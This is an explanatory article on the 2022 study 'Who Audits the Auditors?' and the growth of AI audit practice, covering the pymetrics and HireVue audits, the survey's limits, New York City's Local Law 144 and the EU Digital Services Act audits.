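# "Who Audits the Auditors?": the 2022 study of algorithmic auditors and the building of an AI audit profession

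## What the study set out to learn and how it was done

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, evaluates an AI system against stated criteria such as accuracy, bias or compliance with a law. The auditor reports the findings to the company or agency being audited (the auditee), to the public, or to a regulator. Social scientists had long used audits to detect discrimination, and in the 2010s researchers and journalists applied the method to software. By 2021 companies were buying audits from specialist firms, and lawmakers in New York City, Washington and Brussels were working on rules to require them.

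*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) studies the people who audit algorithms. It came from the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that researches and campaigns against harm from AI systems, and appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The conference record names three authors, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2022). The version that Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) posted online in October 2023 also names Emma Harvey of Cornell University and Martha Czernuszenko, an independent researcher. Some of the authors worked in the field they were studying. Buolamwini, who founded the League, and Raji had exposed racial and gender bias in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis tool, without the company's involvement, as The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) recounts.

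### A word without an agreed meaning

In early 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered algorithmic reviews. Nothing required those firms to offer the same kind of review. Jacob Appel, chief strategist at one of them, said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that an algorithm audit was whatever the auditor offered.

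A year later HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) compared three vendors of hiring software that each said they had had an AI audit. One had paid computer scientists to test its code, another had hired consultants to read documents and interview people, and the third had an outside company check its chatbot's vocabulary for ageist or gendered words. Ryan Carrier called such work "a consulting gig", though he has a stake in the matter because his organisation, ForHumanity, runs a certification course for auditors.

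An employer choosing between these vendors, or an applicant rejected by their software, learns very little from the word "audited". Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue that claims that a system has been audited could make harm worse, because they are hard to verify. The researchers set out to learn which methods and tools auditors used, what standards were emerging and what obstacles auditors faced. They also asked whether auditors examined harm to real people, and whether they considered reports of harm from systems already in use.

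### Three kinds of auditor

The study sorts auditors by their contractual relationship with the auditee. Payment, access and publicity largely follow from that relationship.

| Auditor | Relationship and payment | Access | Who usually sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | A team inside the organisation that builds or uses the system, on its payroll | Usually wide, including code and data | Colleagues and managers, rarely the public |
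| Second-party | An outside auditor working under contract to the auditee, which pays | Whatever the auditee agrees to provide | The auditee, and others if the contract and the auditee allow it |
| Third-party | A journalist, academic, civil society group or regulator with no contract with the auditee | Often only what an outsider can collect | Often the public |

Each position has a drawback. Amazon's own reviewers found that an experimental hiring tool discriminated against women, and the company dropped it, but the public learned of this only when a Reuters reporter uncovered it. The news organisation ProPublica needed no permission to publish its finding that a tool for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But outsiders may have to work without the code, and Raji told The Markup that they then risk breaking laws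 on computer access.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has since adopted the same classification to distinguish the incentives involved. But many later laws and proposals call any outside auditor "third-party", even one the auditee pays. This ambiguity was already causing problems in 2021.

### Two audits of hiring software

pymetrics sold employers a screening test in which job applicants play short online games. A model compares each applicant's play with that of the employer's successful staff and recommends the applicant or does not. The company maintained that it released no model that broke the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a selection process draws suspicion when one group's pass rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. In 2020 it signed a contract with Northeastern University, worth $104,465, to have that claim checked.

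*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the auditors tried to stay independent of pymetrics, the company they audited. The money went to the university as a grant and arrived in full before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. The company could read a draft thirty days before publication but could not edit it. The auditors examined source code and seven completed client projects, then fed the software manipulated data to try to get a biased model past the checks, but could not. Wilson has posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report online in *Algorithm Audits*.

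The audit was far more open than most at the time, but it was still a second-party audit. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. Wilson and colleagues state that the company's staff helped with the background, design and discussion of the paper but did not alter the audit's methods or results. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter. Wilson and colleagues called their method a "cooperative audit", but they too presented it as a way to draw companies into more "third-party" audits.

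The two sides had also agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness or test combinations of race and gender. The auditors also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the test job by job. On that basis, 10.62% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a gap that was statistically significant and large enough to break the rule.

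Wilson and colleagues checked whether the software applied the rule to a standing test group before a model's release. Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants afterwards, so these figures do not refute the audit. An employer who heard only that pymetrics had passed an audit could easily have thought the audit measured outcomes for real applicants.

The other case is HireVue, whose software scored recorded video interviews and games. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), data scientist Cathy O'Neil's firm. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation and asked people inside and outside the company how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. The outsiders included a client and groups representing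 minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then ranked the concerns and agreed on remedies with HireVue. It did not analyse the training data or the code. ORCAA acknowledged that the audit was not comprehensive, that the chosen use was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and that it had accepted HireVue's word on which remedies were in place.

HireVue's announcement (2021) called the same use "representative". It also quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias, but added the company's name in brackets before "assessments", which made a finding about one product line seem to apply to the company's assessments in general. HireVue pointed out in its defence that the announcement specified which assessment ORCAA had audited.

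Alex Engler, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of placing the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue's chief executive denied misrepresenting the audit, and the company told The Markup that it had made the report public. VentureBeat found that anyone could read the report after signing a legal agreement, which partly explains why the two sides described it so differently. According to HR Brew, the full report could be downloaded from HireVue's website by April 2022.

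Both audits were second-party audits, but only one team had read the code. Engler points out that the academics had other income while ORCAA depended on selling audits, and suspects that this affected how thorough each could be. Two cases can't settle that, but they do show that the three categories describe an auditor's incentives and reveal little about how thorough the audit was. For this reason, Costanza-Chock and colleagues concluded from the two cases that auditing needs standard methods and disclosure rules.

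### The catalogue, the interviews and the survey

The authors began with a "field scan", a search for people and organisations involved "to some degree" in AI auditing. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations. These included academics, campaigners and regulators as well as auditors, so 438 is not a count of auditors, and nobody knew in 2021 how many auditors there were.

The authors picked leading figures from the catalogue for ten Zoom interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. All interviewees answered the same lead questions and any relevant follow-ups, and could check their transcripts afterwards. Four were first-party auditors, four were second-party auditors, and one was Meredith Whittaker, a researcher at AI Now. Only one, a journalist, was a third-party auditor, although the paper credits these independent outsiders with alerting the public to algorithmic harm. The interviewees included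 Polli, the head of pymetrics, whom the study classes as a first-party auditor, and O'Neil, the head of ORCAA. The paper also discusses their own audits.

The interviews shaped an online survey, open from 23 September to 29 October 2021. The authors first wrote to people in the catalogue by email, LinkedIn and Twitter, then posted the link publicly on social media and sent it to the Algorithmic Justice League's newsletter list. Of the 152 people who responded, 56 had personally worked on an audit, and only they answered the detailed questions about practice. The other 96 gave their views on matters such as regulation.

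The 56 auditors included 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. Respondents could choose more than one role, so these categories cover at most 39 people, and at least 17 people who had worked on an audit placed themselves in none of them. Comparisons between the categories therefore leave out at least 30 percent of the auditors in the sample.

### How much weight the sample can bear

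The appendix to *Who Audits the Auditors?* shows that only 57 responses came from the invited list, or 13% of the 438 people in the catalogue. The other 95 responses, 62.5% of the total, came through public outreach, for which there is no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link. Readers of the League's newsletter had already chosen to follow an organisation that campaigns for accountable AI. This probably pushes the answers towards yes on whether the law should require audits, though it may matter little on technical questions.

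The sample was also geographically narrow. Ninety respondents, or 59%, were in the United States, as were 34 of the 56 auditors. Africa, Asia and South America each had one auditor, and Australia had none.

Then there is plain sampling error. Suppose that half of a group gives a certain answer. By the Wilson score method, a standard way to put a margin on a percentage from a small sample, the 95% interval runs from 50% minus *m* to 50% plus *m*, where

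*m* = 1.96 / (2 × √(*n* + 1.96²))

and *n* is the number of people who answered. For all 152 respondents the margin is about 8 percentage points, and for the 56 auditors about 13. For ten third-party auditors it is 26, so 5 out of 10 is compatible with anything from roughly 24% to 76% of the group they stand for.

Some of the published percentages are based on fewer than ten people. On one question about bias audits, the paper reports that 38% of third-party auditors disagreed. At most eleven people answered, and the only fraction that then rounds to 38% is three out of eight, which has a confidence interval of about 14% to 69%. All these margins assume a random sample, but this sample was not random, and no formula can calculate the error that comes from who chose to reply. A gap of ten or twenty points between first-, second- and third-party auditors is therefore at most a reason for further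 research.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that their respondents may not represent AI auditors as a whole. They wrote only in English, did not search every region systematically, and could not invite the auditors behind several audits that came out too late. The study concentrated on professional auditors and did not systematically cover community-led audits or "evocative" audits, Buolamwini's term for work that shows what a biased system does to particular people. The researchers concede that they may have missed people who reject the word "audit", since some practitioners prefer to speak of impact assessments or of red teams, groups that attack a system to find its faults. They also did not collect auditors' demographic details, although they hold that it matters who does the auditing.

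## What auditors reported and what the authors recommended

Costanza-Chock and colleagues drew six policy recommendations from the survey and the interviews:

1. The law should require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. People should receive notice when an algorithm makes decisions about them.
3. Auditees should have to disclose key parts of the findings so that other experts can review them.
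4. Audits should take account of real-world harm, with standard ways to report it and respond to it.
5. Auditors should directly involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Auditors should themselves undergo formal evaluation and, potentially, accreditation.

"Who Audits the Auditors?" describes the first four recommendations as widely supported and the last two as more controversial among practitioners. All the figures describe opinion and practice in autumn 2021, almost two years before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of certain hiring tools.

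### Mandatory audits

The 152 respondents ranked 13 possible regulatory measures, and a law requiring audits came first. Mandatory audits had the support of 95% of respondents, with 53% wanting them only for high-stakes systems and 42% for every AI system. In their recommendations, Costanza-Chock and colleagues attribute the 95% to "AI auditors", but it is the share among all respondents, of whom only 56 were auditors. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a study of the tools auditors use, likewise describes all 152 as audit practitioners. The mistake matters little for this question. If everyone answered, only eight people did not support a mandate, so at least 48 of the 56 auditors (86%) did.

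Only 1% of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient, and 89% agreed at least somewhat that companies ignore ethical problems with AI until they face public pressure. The auditors said their two biggest barriers were companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of Parity, said that many legal teams felt safer from legal inquiry if they did not know how much their models discriminated. Whittaker said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". A legal duty to be audited would make it much harder for companies to avoid learning about these problems.

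It would not make companies act on what they learned. Of 43 auditors who described their unmet needs, 28 (65%) could not get auditees to commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) had no power to require changes before a system's release. About 80% had recommended changes that were never carried out. That figure includes anyone who had ever seen a recommendation ignored, so it does not measure how much of auditors' advice companies reject. The 65% figure is more informative because it describes what auditors lacked when they began work. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires some form of sanction. Costanza-Chock and colleagues ask regulators to develop "compliance mechanisms" but do not specify them.

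The duty would fall on both the company that sells a system and the one that uses it. Vendors tend to blame clients for misuse, while clients blame vendors for flawed models. Among the respondents, 86% held both responsible.

### What the standards should require

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made audit tools that the researchers listed. Reid Blackman, head of the consultancy Virtue, explained that such tools are not enough because they calculate several measures of fairness that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so someone has to make an ethical decision about which measure suits the case.

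Auditors were more likely to examine data and models than the organisations behind them. Of the 46 who answered, more than three-quarters checked the system's accuracy or fairness on training or sample data, but only about half looked at the company's working environment and engineering process. Most auditors (74%) said they assessed fairness for groups beyond those the law protects. But age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half said they considered.

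A further 65% said they tested combinations such as race and gender together, but the researchers could not check this because so few auditors shared their work. The interviews with pymetrics suggest why auditors may do less of this testing than they intend. Alex Vaughan, its chief science officer, said that very small groups yield too little data. Polli feared that adjusting a model for combined groups could breach US law on disparate treatment, which restricts treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

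Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the law should define what an audit entails (47%) or provide only standards and guidelines (53%). O'Sullivan worried that a loose requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses" selling cursory audits, while O'Neil worried that the law would define audits too narrowly. A single law could have both problems if it required one narrow calculation and set few quality standards for the rest of the audit. Research cited in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) supports O'Neil's concern by describing how audits could comply with Local Law 144 and still be incomplete assessments of bias.

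Standards seem to have become more familiar soon after the survey. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 auditors in seven countries between April and August 2022. The auditors mentioned dozens of regulations, standards and frameworks, and the researchers saw practice beginning to converge on the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. But knowing about a standard is not enough to audit against it, and these auditors still complained that nobody could tell them how to test for something as common as bias. The problem has persisted. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, reports that more than half the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

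### Notice and disclosure

Respondents ranked a duty to notify people about automated decisions second among the 13 measures. One interviewee, a journalist, said that algorithms do most harm where they are least visible. Someone who does not know that software rejected their application has no reason to question the decision. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want people to be able to opt out and appeal, and want auditors to check that these procedures work. In 2021, 46% of auditors assessed appeals processes. The authors concede that a legal duty to notify may change little by itself, since companies do not always comply with the one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

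Outside auditors may not know which systems are in use. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners, several of whom wanted companies to disclose their AI systems, along with the intended uses, expected users and past audit results. A notice to each affected person would provide only part of that information.

In the survey, 82% of respondents favoured making disclosure of audit results compulsory. Of all respondents, 42% wanted the full code, methods and results released, while 39% wanted only key metrics. Costanza-Chock and colleagues again attribute the overall figure to auditors, which matters more here because up to 28 respondents did not support compulsory disclosure. If all of them were auditors, support among auditors would be only 50%.

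In practice, auditors were much more secretive. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did. The authors reply that a legal duty to disclose would prevent clients from insisting on complete secrecy, since they could not avoid disclosure by choosing a more discreet auditor. This is a good argument for a law rather than a professional code, which would bind only the auditors who signed it.

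"Who Audits the Auditors?" leaves open who should see the results of an audit. Restaurant inspections are public, but the airline industry keeps its safety audits in a database that approved parties can consult on request. Publishing every detail of an AI audit could help competitors or people who want to abuse the system.

The authors also suggest that auditors earn trust by publishing. They asked respondents to name "best in class" auditors, and everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. O'Neil received nine mentions, Wilson three and Chowdhury two. The study lists six for Buolamwini, Raji and Timnit Gebru, who had audited facial analysis software with Buolamwini.

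These answers are weak evidence that publishing audits increases trust in an auditor. Respondents could name only people they had heard of, and an auditor whose reports are all confidential is unlikely to become well known. Auditors who publish their results would therefore dominate the list even if publishing had no effect on trust. Buolamwini and Raji also co-wrote the study, which recruited respondents partly through the newsletter of Buolamwini's organisation. The published audit cited for O'Neil is ORCAA's HireVue report, which was not freely available at first. The list does show that these auditors kept the respect of some of their peers after publishing. To find out whether publishing increased that respect, researchers would have to compare them with equally prominent auditors who keep their results private.

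### Harm and the people at risk

Respondents ranked systematic reporting of harm third among the 13 measures, but many auditors made little use of such reports. Of the 46 who answered, 35% did not know about incident reporting or left it out of their audits, and another 30% considered reports of harm but did not treat them as critical. The authors write that 65% of auditors thought it important to analyse real-world harm, but that figure seems to include the 30% who said it was not critical.

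Of 43 auditors, 18 lacked access to incident reports from systems already in use. Polli said that people could send pymetrics feedback but that the company did not ask for it. One internal audit lead at a technology company described searching for complaints and relying on activists to raise them. Another, at a social media company, said that its existing reporting system did not solve the problem by itself. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to report incidents, and to set standards for how companies respond. That could help auditors who have no reports, but it would help less where victims do not know that an algorithm was involved, which is one reason the recommendation depends on telling people when an algorithm is used. Ojewale and colleagues add that existing public incident databases often rely on second-hand accounts and may not examine the causes of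 harm in depth.

Auditors disagreed more about involving the people at risk. Nineteen of 46 (41%) called it critical to their work, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done it. Others may have done it too, since only seven auditors shared any documentation, and the authors acknowledge that client confidentiality may explain why some did not.

Interviewees described obstacles to involving communities. The audit lead at the social media company had seen many workshops and "lots of sticky notes" but had never seen them change a model. An internal audit lead at a technology company recalled that the company had fired people who opposed its contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, and did not expect it to consult communities that might cause it to lose such contracts. Whittaker thought that proper involvement often meant travelling to people and spending time with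 them, which is slow and has no set method.

The 34 auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues seldom consulted the public or vulnerable groups either. All came from the private sector, so the finding is weak evidence about journalists or campaign groups. Practitioners who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues supported participation but warned of "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show, and called for fair compensation. The main argument for the fifth recommendation is therefore that people who live with a system can identify harms that do not show up in its data. Most auditors surveyed had not yet made consulting them central to their work.

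### Evaluating the auditors

Accreditation was one of the three lowest-ranked of the 13 measures, and 75 respondents put it last. Many people in the field therefore considered it less urgent than audits, notice or incident reporting. They did not necessarily oppose it, since even someone who supported all 13 measures had to put one last.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering accreditation, because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers. O'Neil feared that technically skilled but naive auditors could agree to a narrow audit without recognising that the client was gaming the process. Mandatory audits would make this problem more serious, because companies that want only to comply would also seek audits. If anyone can call themselves an auditor, those companies can look for the least demanding one.

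The authors warned that accreditation could become a "rubber stamp" or exclude the journalists, researchers and community groups who expose harmful systems from outside. They suggested that a professional organisation, a public agency or an international standards body might run it, but did not choose between them. They also called for better training, tools and mentoring, whether or not accreditation followed.

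An accreditor would also need to know what a good audit looks like. When Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they measured success, many had no specific measure, and some had never thought about it that way. The auditors mentioned finishing the report, reducing bias in a model or seeing a client adopt their advice. Whether a client adopts the advice is an unreliable test of the auditor, because clients can ignore a sound audit or follow a poor one.

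### Access and independence

None of the six recommendations would give auditors a right of access to AI systems, although auditors reported lack of access as a barrier. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, but no first-party auditors did. The groups were very small, but the difference fits the access each kind of auditor usually has.

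A mandate might push companies to open their systems to auditors they hire, but it would not help a journalist or academic without a contract. The journalist in the 2022 study called the law probably the biggest barrier, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, could make it a crime to collect data in breach of a website's terms. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the act, but the journalist still felt threatened by the law. Companies can also retaliate without going to court. In 2021, as Ojewale and colleagues recount, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data donated by users to audit its advertising. Facebook first suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, required this, but backtracked after the regulator called the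 statement inaccurate.

Outside auditors disagree about how much they need a company's cooperation. A campaigner interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, and complained that companies tended to admit only auditors who would praise the technology. A journalist in the same study thought inside access could be a "trap" and preferred to analyse a system's outputs, because these are what affect people. The journalist would find an exemption from the anti-hacking law more useful than access on a company's terms.

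The first recommendation calls for "independent" audits, but the authors set no detailed rules for independence. They do not say who should choose or pay the auditor, or whether an auditor may sell other services to the same client. Later proposals go much further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, calls for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms.

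### Which audits led to change

Tools for auditors mostly help with evaluating systems rather than with what happens afterwards. Of the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued, more than 180 help auditors choose or manage standards and well over 100 analyse a system's performance. Only two help communicate the results, and just over a dozen support campaigns for change. Many of the practitioners also wanted better evaluation tools, so the number of these tools does not prove that they meet auditors' needs.

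In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for the consequences of audits. They collected 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022 and examined selected work by journalists, civil society groups, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies. Journalists' audits had the most impact. They contributed to the withdrawal of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients and to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Civil society groups often achieved change through the courts. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, as were those of most consultants' audits.

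It can be hard to tell whether an audit caused a company to change. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, but Birhane and colleagues point out that it did so only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. This fits the view of most respondents in 2021 that companies act under public pressure.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goals, target and communication can matter more than whether the auditor has a contract with the auditee. They call every auditor with such a contract "internal", which combines the first-party and second-party auditors of the 2022 study. The same five researchers also wrote the study of audit tools, and one of them, Raji, co-wrote *Who Audits the Auditors?*, so the three works are not fully independent. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the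 most prominent outlets, whose successes are well documented. They would probably find no public evidence of a confidential audit that persuaded a company to abandon a harmful system.

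## What happened where the law required audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 also makes employers publish the results, so it is the closest test so far of the mandatory audits and public disclosure that most respondents to the 2021 survey wanted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of very large online platforms, with a wider scope and much stronger rights of access than under New York's law.

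### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. Every year, they must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

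The vendors that build and sell the software have no duties under the law. Groves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere and that employment law usually regulates employers' decisions. But most employers lease their tools, so the employer is responsible for the audit while the vendor holds the model and often the data.

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the agency's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, note that two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered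 their tools exempt.

The law defines an independent auditor as an outside expert with no financial stake in the product or the employer, not counting the audit fee. Much of the writing on the law therefore calls these auditors "third-party", but in the 2022 study's terms they are second-party, because the employer hires and pays them.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. (For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.) Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women, or 30%, and 100 of 250 men, or 40%. The impact ratio for women is

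0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

which is below the 0.8 line of the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish this figure, and the employer can go on using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies, but the city's law has no minimum ratio and no duty to fix anything. Its drafters expected publicity to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

### How many employers published an audit

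About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report where the students could not find it, kept the result of an audit private, or never heard of the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count only the employers that complied, and they concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination.

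Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. A single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.75 could help the people bringing it. Across the 13 distinct reports in the study, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Most tools may have met the rule, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, and the published reports alone cannot rule it out.

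### What auditors could see

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews do not cover the whole market. Some of the researchers had taken part in the city's consultation on its draft rules.

The auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Wright and colleagues add that employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Requiring employers to have their tools audited therefore did not remove the barrier that second-party auditors had reported in the 2021 survey.

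Interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues distinguish four auditor roles with different functions and services. The law requires only a report, so auditors who want to reduce discrimination have to do so in other ways, such as advising on model design or governance. That work may help applicants more than the report does, but it also gives the auditor more business to lose by upsetting the client.

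### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register and some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

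Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the rest were unclear about their data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random and others used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, but neither method can show how a tool treats real people.

Even an audit based on real records may contain little or no data from the company that posts it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling can also hide differences between jobs, as it did in the overall ratio for pymetrics applicants.

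The audits were hard to compare. In 54% of them at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In 62% of audits Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not identify the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

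Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The reports in that study averaged about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios spread across many audits can produce both figures.

Even these results depend on who stated their race and sex. Some applicants had not done so in 83% of the audits, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing applicants could move a ratio. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

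*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Both figures assume that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the earlier example had included 50 more applicants who did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anything from 60/250 (24%) to 110/250 (44%). The impact ratio could be anything from 0.60 to 1.10, given the men's rate of 40%.

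On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share falls to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the extreme case is unlikely, and the calculation shows only how much bias the missing data could hide. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

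### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who do not know whether the law covers a tool are unlikely to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published theirs.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Nobody has established that all of these were breaches, and one company may account for several,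 so the figures do not show that over half of the companies broke the law.

Complaints also often failed to reach the agency, including 75% of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help deciding whether a company had broken the law. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, so it benefits if they take the risk seriously, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also says the Comptroller found "significant enforcement gaps".

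The agency accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. That forecast is about the agency's work in general, and it is not yet clear whether hiring tools will get much of the attention. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also calls for a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

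### The Digital Services Act's annual audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits examine each company's compliance with the act, and algorithms are only part of what they cover. They check how the company handles illegal content, protects children and explains its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. The companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections.

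Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the platform to pay for the audit and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) extends that access to computer systems, testing environments and staff.

The rules on independence are also stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot sell the platform related services in the year before or the year after the audit. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform chooses the auditor and checks that the auditor meets these conditions, so this too is a second-party audit.

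For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform publishes the report and attaches its contract with the auditor, but can remove confidential information. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the platform must also publish a response explaining what it will change or why it rejects the auditor's recommendations.

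### What the platform audits showed

Platforms published the first 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Holznagel read most of the reports and found, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), that the auditors had made little use of their powers. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the act as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so where the law was unclear, EY largely checked whether Meta had followed its own interpretation.

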